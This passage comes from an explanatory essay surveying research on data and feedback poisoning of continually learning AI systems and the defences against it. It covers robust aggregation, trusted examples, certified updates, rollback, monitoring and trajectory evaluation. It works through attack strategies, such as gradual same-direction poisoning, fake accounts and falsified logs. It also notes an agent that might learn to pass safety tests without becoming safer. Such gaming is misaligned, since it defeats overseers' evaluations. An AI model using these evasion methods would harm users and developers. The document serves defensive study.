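$$w_t = \arg\min_{w} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t} \Big\}.$$

The first part is the loss on the new data, and the second penalises moving away from the previous weights. The settings $H_t$ determine which changes the penalty discourages most. Whether the model recovers depends on how often the attacker strikes, how strongly, and whether the false data pushes in a consistent direction:

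| Tasks poisoned | Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Pushes in a consistent direction | No guarantee of recovery |
| A fixed share | Unlimited noise with no direction | No guarantee of recovery |
| A fixed share | Limited noise with no direction | Recovery, faster with a tailored defence |
| A fixed number | Any size, with or without a direction | Recovery with a method that detects attacks |

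A simple average shows why the share of false data matters. Suppose a delivery takes three days, and the shop's assistant estimates this by averaging batches of records. If 5% of the batches say five days, the estimate settles at 3.1. If only ten batches ever say five days, the estimate is 3.02 after 1,000 batches and 3.0002 after 100,000. Hu and Duan explain that when directed attacks make up a fixed share of the data, the false data can look statistically the same as a genuine change in the world. A model that rejected all such data would also fail to learn about genuine changes.

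Their method for rare attacks compares the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier ones. If the result looks abnormal, the system discards both updates, since the comparison doesn't show which was poisoned. With $K$ poisoned tasks among $T$, the remaining error is of order $K^2/T$. To avoid rejecting clean tasks, the method uses a threshold that rises with $\sqrt{T}$, so an attack of that size can go undetected. $K$ such attacks shift the average by about $K\sqrt{T}/T$, and squaring this gives $K^2/T$. If the number of poisoned tasks grows tenfold, the total number of tasks must therefore grow a hundredfold to keep the error the same.

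Hu and Duan tested the method on image recognition, poisoning 10 of 100 tasks. The method detected every attack, even though the model's accuracy gave little sign of a problem in one of the two tests. A standard method that retrains on stored examples resisted these rare attacks better than one that only penalises change, but it did worse when attacks were frequent.

The proof of recovery covers only linear models with false labels, where every task has the same correct solution. A run of 100 tasks also can't show whether the attacker will stop after poisoning ten tasks or keep poisoning one in ten, and under the theory the model recovers in only one of these cases.

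### Asking a trusted mentor

Retraining comes too late for a mistake that nobody can undo. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour, on the assumption that the agent can recover. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a high average, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

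Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. In general, any algorithm must either keep asking constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), lets an adversary choose the whole environment and the mentor's policy, but the mentor "simply reports" that policy when asked. As in the courier example, the agent faces hostile conditions but receives honest reports.

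*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a person and asks for help when it is unsure. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the person, each with a probability of being correct, and considers only those whose probability is high enough. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the person for help.

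Suppose the shop's assistant considers two models of the manager. In one, the manager grants 10% of late refund requests, and in the other, 90%. The lowest probability either model gives is 10% for granting a request and 10% for refusing it, so the assistant asks the manager 80% of the time. As the manager answers, one model becomes much more likely than the other, and the assistant asks less often.

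While the true model remains on the list, the probability that the agent takes a given action without asking for help never exceeds the probability that the person would take it. If the true model starts with probability $w$ and the cut-off for the list is $\alpha$, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $w = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is about 98.9%. Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agency whose clients leave if its restaurant recommendations don't suit them. The agent began with about half a million possible models of the employee it imitated. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

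Cohen and colleagues count it as a weakness that the true model must be on the original list and that somebody must choose the cut-off well. Their strongest results also require a "fair" environment, one that reacts to an action the same way whether the agent or the person chose it. Fraudsters who are honest with the manager and try to cheat only the assistant break this condition. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the same cautious imitator to limit what a reinforcement learning agent may do, and notes that the agent may keep needing human oversight.

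The guarantee also applies to whoever answers the questions. Suppose the manager grants 10% of late requests, and the assistant starts out 95% confident of this, with the other 5% on a false model in which the manager grants 90%. An impostor intercepts the assistant's questions and says each time to grant the refund. Each answer is nine times as likely under the false model as under the true one, so after four answers the true model's probability is below 0.3%, which is under the 1% cut-off. The assistant now considers only the false model, so it grants 90% of late requests and stops asking. If the manager regains control of the channel the next day, the manager can't correct the assistant by answering its questions, because it no longer asks any.

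## Defences and the assumptions they bring with them

The impostor who posed as the manager needed only four answers to corrupt the shop's assistant permanently. The shop could have limited how much four answers could change the assistant's behaviour, compared them with answers it knew to be genuine, restricted what any update could change, or monitored the channel for a sudden change of tone. Researchers have working methods or detailed proposals for each of these defences. Each adds a new assumption, as do decoupled feedback, quantilisation, label trimming and corruption-robust regret bounds.

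### Limiting what one source can change

Training usually computes how each example would change the weights and applies the average. Suppose feedback from five users would change one weight by 1, 1, 2, 2 and 100, and the 100 comes from an attacker. The average is 21.2. The median is 2, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is about 1.7.

*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) points out that under plain averaging, a single poisoned example can push an update anywhere. The paper studies two replacements, the geometric median and a clipped mean, that resist this as long as honest examples outnumber poisoned ones. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed changes, and the clipped mean limits how far any single change can move the result.

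Protecting each update doesn't automatically protect the finished model, because an attacker who shifts every update slightly in the same direction may move the model a long way over thousands of updates. A defence's error bound can also grow with the number of weights, $d$. Taking the median separately for each weight is simple and fast, but according to *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), part of its error bound grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For the trimmed mean, that part grows with $d$. To see where the square root comes from, suppose an attacker shifts each of a million weights by 0.001. The model then moves a distance of $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$.

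Stronger methods avoid this growth in theory. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attack that adapts to the practical versions of these methods and makes the bias grow with $\sqrt{d}$ again. In response, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a method with strong bounds that is fast enough for large networks. The method nullified many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

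None of this helps once an attacker controls most of the accounts, which is also true of the median across raters. A cap on ratings per account is similarly weak against an attacker who can open many accounts. With a cap of five, the attacker who planted invented facts using 200 ratings would need 40 accounts, which cost £400 if each requires a £10 subscription and almost nothing if sign-up is free. The cap also discards honest feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the product best.

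### Letting users vote only on whole versions

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2026) limits influence more radically. An algorithm makes a random change to a model, and the result is compared with the best version so far, either by users or on a test set. The algorithm receives only the winner of each comparison, which it uses to choose the next change. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 150 comparisons pass on at most 150 bits of information about the data, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes on billions of bits in one step.

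Suppose $s$ independent preferences decide each comparison by majority, and an attacker can alter up to $m$ of them each time. Labiad and colleagues give this bound:

$$P(\text{the final model changes}) \leq \frac{b(2m+1)}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

The square root reflects how much honest votes vary. If a million people have no real preference and choose at random, the winner's total typically differs from half a million by several hundred, so one or two altered votes seldom matter. With 150 comparisons the bound gives:

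| Preferences per comparison | Altered preferences per comparison | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 18% |
| 1 million | 10 | No guarantee |
| 100 million | 10 | 13% |
| 100 million | 100 | No guarantee |
| 10 billion | 100 | 12% |

A developer needs about a hundred times as many voters to tolerate ten times as many altered votes. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the votes, however small, therefore defeats the guarantee once the system is large enough.

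The formula also seems to understate the attacker's chance of success by a factor of up to two. It fits an attacker who always backs the same version, such as the newer one. An attacker who sees the votes and overturns whichever version is ahead succeeds more often. With 100 evenly split voters and five alterable votes, the formula gives 44% for one comparison, but this attacker can overturn the honest result 68% of the time. The protection still grows with the number of voters in the same way.

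Even a successful attacker can only choose between versions that the algorithm proposed, which gives them much less power than writing training examples would. But learning is slow because every comparison needs a full pass over the data. On a test of school mathematics, 300 comparisons raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 56.7% and a smaller one from 80.0% to 83.6%. In another experiment, 1,200 comparisons gained 3.9 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

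Labiad and colleagues see the method as a way to learn from billions of users anonymously. Anonymity protects users but makes it harder to tell whether each vote came from a different person.

### Choosing between explanations with a few trusted examples

Taking a median does not help when most of the data is false. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a learner can still narrow the truth down to a short list of candidates, assuming that a share $\alpha$ of the data is genuine and the rest may be anything.

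Suppose the shop has 1,000 reports of how long deliveries take. A quarter are honest and cluster around three days, and attackers have split the rest evenly between five, seven and nine days. The learner can't tell which cluster is honest by counting, because all four are the same size, but it can report all four answers and guarantee that one is about right. Attackers who claim three and a half days to blend in with the honest reports can shift that answer only a little. Those who claim something very different form a separate cluster.

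When the task is to estimate an average, the best answer on the list has an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, ignoring logarithms, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest data. That is about $1.4\sigma$ when half the data is honest and $3.2\sigma$ when a tenth is.

The learner can then use a few verified examples to pick the right answer from the list. If the manager times two or three deliveries in person and they take about three days, she can rule out the other clusters. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 1,000 candidates needs about three times as many as a list of ten. To estimate a single number, the manager could just as well average the timed deliveries and ignore the reports. The method is more useful when the learner has to estimate thousands of numbers at once, because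 it can then need far fewer verified examples than there are numbers. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough lists, which made the chosen answer rough too, and works on making the lists more precise.

The verified examples must come from the same distribution as the honest data, and there must be enough of them to cover whatever the attacker targets. Suppose two candidate models differ only on late refunds, which make up 0.5% of requests. Ten verified requests, drawn at random, have a 95% chance of containing no late refunds, so they are unlikely to distinguish the two models. The shop would need about 600 for a 95% chance of including at least one. The logarithmic guarantee applies to overall accuracy, so it offers little protection against an attack on a rare topic unless the shop guesses the topic and collects examples of it.

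If an agent keeps learning, the shop also has to keep refreshing the trusted set, or the set becomes irrelevant. A set of lamp requests, for example, doesn't cover sofas. But if the shop refreshes the set from live conversations, each refresh gives an attacker a chance to add requests to it.

### Restricting what an update may do

Another approach tolerates bad data but limits the damage it can do to the weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the current weights in which the model is guaranteed to meet a chosen standard. If training produces weights outside the region, the software moves them back to its edge.

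Consider a model with two weights, 2 and 1, which adds them to score a harmful request and refuses it if the score is at least 1. The score is now 3. If each weight may fall by up to 0.9, the lowest possible score is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the model still refuses. Should an update try to cut the first weight to 0.5, the software sets it to 1.1. This works whatever data produced the update, including data an attacker chose. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update method by the condition

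$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\phi(\theta + \mathcal{M}(\theta, \mathcal{D}'), x, y)\big] \leq \delta \quad \text{for every dataset } \mathcal{D}'.$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\mathcal{M}$ is the change that training on the data $\mathcal{D}'$ makes to them, and $\phi$ is a measure of failure, such as the error rate, on inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$ from a distribution $P$. Developers estimate the average from a sample, so they need a safety margin for sampling error. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 99% confidence from 1,000 held-out examples, they must show that no weights in the region have an error rate above 5.2% on those examples.

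In the language experiments, they certified a single linear layer that detects hate speech or judges sentiment, using text representations from frozen commercial and open models. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, though accuracy on the new one was sometimes slightly lower. Extending this to whole language models looks hard. The method bounds the output by tracking a range of possible values through each layer, and those ranges widen with depth, so the early layers of a deep network may be able to change very little.

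Safety constraints can also limit learning. In a test with handwritten digits, a model confined to a basic certified region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. It reached 73% when the researchers used a sample of that task to decide which weights to leave free. However, a developer doesn't always know what an agent will need to learn next.

The certificate covers only the chosen measure on the chosen distribution. If ordinary requests never contain a backdoor's trigger, an update could add the backdoor without raising the measured error. A guarantee about average error also allows all the errors to fall on one kind of shopper. The starting model has to be sound too, because the region would preserve its existing faults as well as its good behaviour.

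Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, filter the examples instead. They found that examples calling for unusually large weight changes do the most harm to a model's safety training, even when their content is benign. Many of these come from tasks with very short answers, where the model would have written more. Their method first discards examples that the model finds unusually easy or hard. It then measures how strongly each remaining example would change the weights, and trains on the 20% of the batch closest to the median.

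Three models were trained on a sequence of ordinary tasks and then sent harmful requests. With standard training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 36.7% of the requests on average. Choosing a fifth of the examples at random lowered this to 31.1%, and the new method lowered it to 10.2%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3%. The method requires 51% more computation.

Nobody had poisoned that training data. An attacker who knows the filter could write examples that each require a change of about median size but all push in the same direction, much as an attacker can raise false rewards gradually to evade a spike detector. The filter may also reject the corrections a developer most wants, because when the manager tells an assistant that a rule it follows confidently is wrong, learning this probably requires a large change.

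### Delay and rollback

A developer can hold back an update while staff test it and review complaints from a small trial. This also delays repairs. At 1,000 decisions a day, waiting a week adds 7,000 decisions to the delay $k$ in Christiano's bound. The method assumes that a fault will appear during the wait, but a false memory or backdoor triggered only by a rare request is unlikely to.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers a more cautious arrangement in which companies could keep agents whose weights can drift without limit mostly in-house, and release snapshots only as often as they can test them thoroughly. The essay also warns that learning one item at a time makes filtering harder. A company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's file can inspect the whole file first, but an attacker can feed a continually learning agent the same examples over several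 months.

A developer can undo a bad update by restoring an earlier version, provided that version is clean and nothing outside it has copied the fault. Suppose a false refund rule enters the assistant's memory on Monday. On Tuesday the shop's warehouse agent reads the shared memory and writes the rule into its own returns procedure. On Friday the manager discovers the rule and restores the assistant to Sunday's version. The next time the two agents exchange notes, the rule returns to the assistant, and it now looks like advice from the warehouse.

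The essay describes this kind of spread between copies of a model through shared memories or weight updates. It prefers text memory to weight changes, but acknowledges that text files are easier for an agent to copy elsewhere. A full rollback would need a record of every agent, skill and dataset that drew on the bad version. It could not reverse refunds already paid, recall emails already sent, or retrieve chat logs that the company has passed on to train its next model.

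An attacker can also exploit rollback to stop an assistant from retaining what it learns. If the shop restores last week's memory every time it finds a planted note, a vandal who plants an obvious one each week can keep the assistant from retaining what honest shoppers teach it. Selective deletion avoids this if the shop has the records needed to do it.

### Watching feedback as it arrives

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such records should contain. In one example, a travel agent learns from ratings which flight providers people like. An attacker uses a network of automated accounts to give five stars whenever the agent picks a fraudulent provider and one star when it picks an honest one.

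Zhang and colleagues would try to catch this by logging who sent each rating, how strongly the system had verified that person's identity, and how fast the ratings arrived. Ratings at fixed intervals suggest a script, and so might a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. The researchers would also check whether less safe answers earn higher rewards and whether the agent's style is becoming more eager to please. Because those two checks cover the agent's answers as well as who rated them, they might have caught a change like GPT-4o's, which sincere users helped to cause.

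For memory, the proposed defences would record who made each change and which notes each answer drew on, so that a note repeatedly linked to unsafe answers stands out. New documents would carry a source, a signature and a level of trust. For weights, the log would show who submitted each update and whether the change was unusually large.

How much this proposal would catch depends on the attacker. Automated accounts can vary their timing, spread across regions and rate other things honestly for a month first. Attackers are also hard to pick out when they are rare. Suppose a monitor catches all 40 fake accounts among a million honest ones but also flags 0.1% of the honest ones, which is 1,000 accounts. Fewer than 4% of the flagged accounts are fake. The developer can leave all 1,040 out of training without losing much data, but can't easily investigate each one or conclude from the alarms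 that an attack is under way.

Monitoring also requires a log that the attacker can't alter. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a coding agent chooses software libraries by their recorded success rate. An attacker falsifies the records so that a secure library appears to fail and a malicious one appears to succeed. Comparing the events sent from users' machines with those received for analysis would reveal changes made in between, but not false reports from the machines themselves.

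### Testing a system that won't stay still

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how a safety test before release goes out of date when the system keeps learning. For example, a coding assistant might refuse to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that people who object usually deserve help, so it refuses less and less. The test results then no longer describe how it behaves, even though no one attacked it.

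Testing more often helps only if the tests keep up with the agent's updates. If an agent updates every five hours and a thorough test takes a day, the agent is already four or five versions ahead when the results arrive. The agent may also learn from the tests and become good at passing them without becoming safer.

Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and retesting it automatically if it passes that limit. This requires a measure of distance, and distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour. Microsoft's researchers were able to plant a harmful behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons, and Bach and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety collapsed abruptly once the weights crossed a boundary. Oxford AIGI would also like to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but says the tools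 for this don't exist yet.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing how a system changes over time rather than a single version of it. Before release, evaluators would run the system through long simulated deployments, some with ordinary users and others with attackers. At intervals they would switch learning off to measure the system's abilities and tendencies, which would also keep it from learning from the tests, and then switch learning back on. The results would be used to train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy will change and how certain that prediction is. If the forecast looked bad, an automatic circuit-breaker could pause learning or restore an earlier state.

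Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles, both familiar from the study of physical systems such as the weather. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If an initial error of 0.1% doubles with every session, it exceeds 100% after ten sessions, and no monitor can predict further ahead.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several lasting patterns, depending on its early experience. Suppose one shop assistant in 50 drifts into refunding everybody, and the other 49 settle on the correct policy. Twenty simulated deployments would have a 67% chance of missing the bad pattern. An attacker makes this worse by looking for the experiences that lead to the bad pattern, so one that ordinary users would almost never produce may be easy to produce on purpose.

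One remedy is to design systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention contractive updates, which bring copies with different pasts closer together when they have the same new experiences. If each update keeps 90% of what the agent had learned before, only about 0.5% of a single poisoned lesson remains after 50 updates. But a good lesson that nobody repeats fades just as quickly, and contraction does little to stop an attacker who keeps sending poisoned lessons.

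They acknowledge that general-purpose systems may be unpredictable however they are designed, and argue that only experiments can settle the question. Memory features are already widely used, so evaluators could start with those. The tests would still depend on how closely the simulated users resemble the people, honest or not, who later interact with the system.

### The risks of not learning

The simplest restriction is to allow no updates at all. *Position* opposes this, arguing that a frozen system also becomes unsafe as the world moves away from its training. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. In a small simulation of balancing a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a frozen controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning adapts.

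The paper's strongest commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to passengers with a system that learned from each match. Lyft gained more than $30 million a year in revenue, and drivers completed millions more rides. Before launching the system worldwide, Lyft alternated between it and the old one to compare them. The system's feedback may also be harder to forge than most, since faking a completed ride takes more effort than pressing a thumbs-up button.

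Freezing a model also has a security drawback, because attackers can practise against a target that never changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could retrain it quickly, which may be a more robust fix than adding another line to its instructions.

*Position* limits its argument to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and mentions that a failing sensor could poison what an agent learns. It recommends continual validation and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. The case for continual learning therefore relies on an assumption that poisoning attacks break. Whether to freeze a system depends partly on how fast the world changes compared with how much of the feedback is false.

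Suppose a frozen shop assistant starts with no errors, and changes in products and policies make it wrong on a further 0.1% of requests each day. A learning assistant keeps up with the changes, but poisoned feedback makes it wrong on a constant 5% of requests. The frozen assistant makes fewer errors than the learning one until day 50. If the shop can retrain the frozen assistant on carefully checked data every month, its error rate never exceeds about 3%. If checking the data takes a year, the learning assistant makes fewer errors for most of that year, although an attacker has chosen which 5% of requests it gets wrong.
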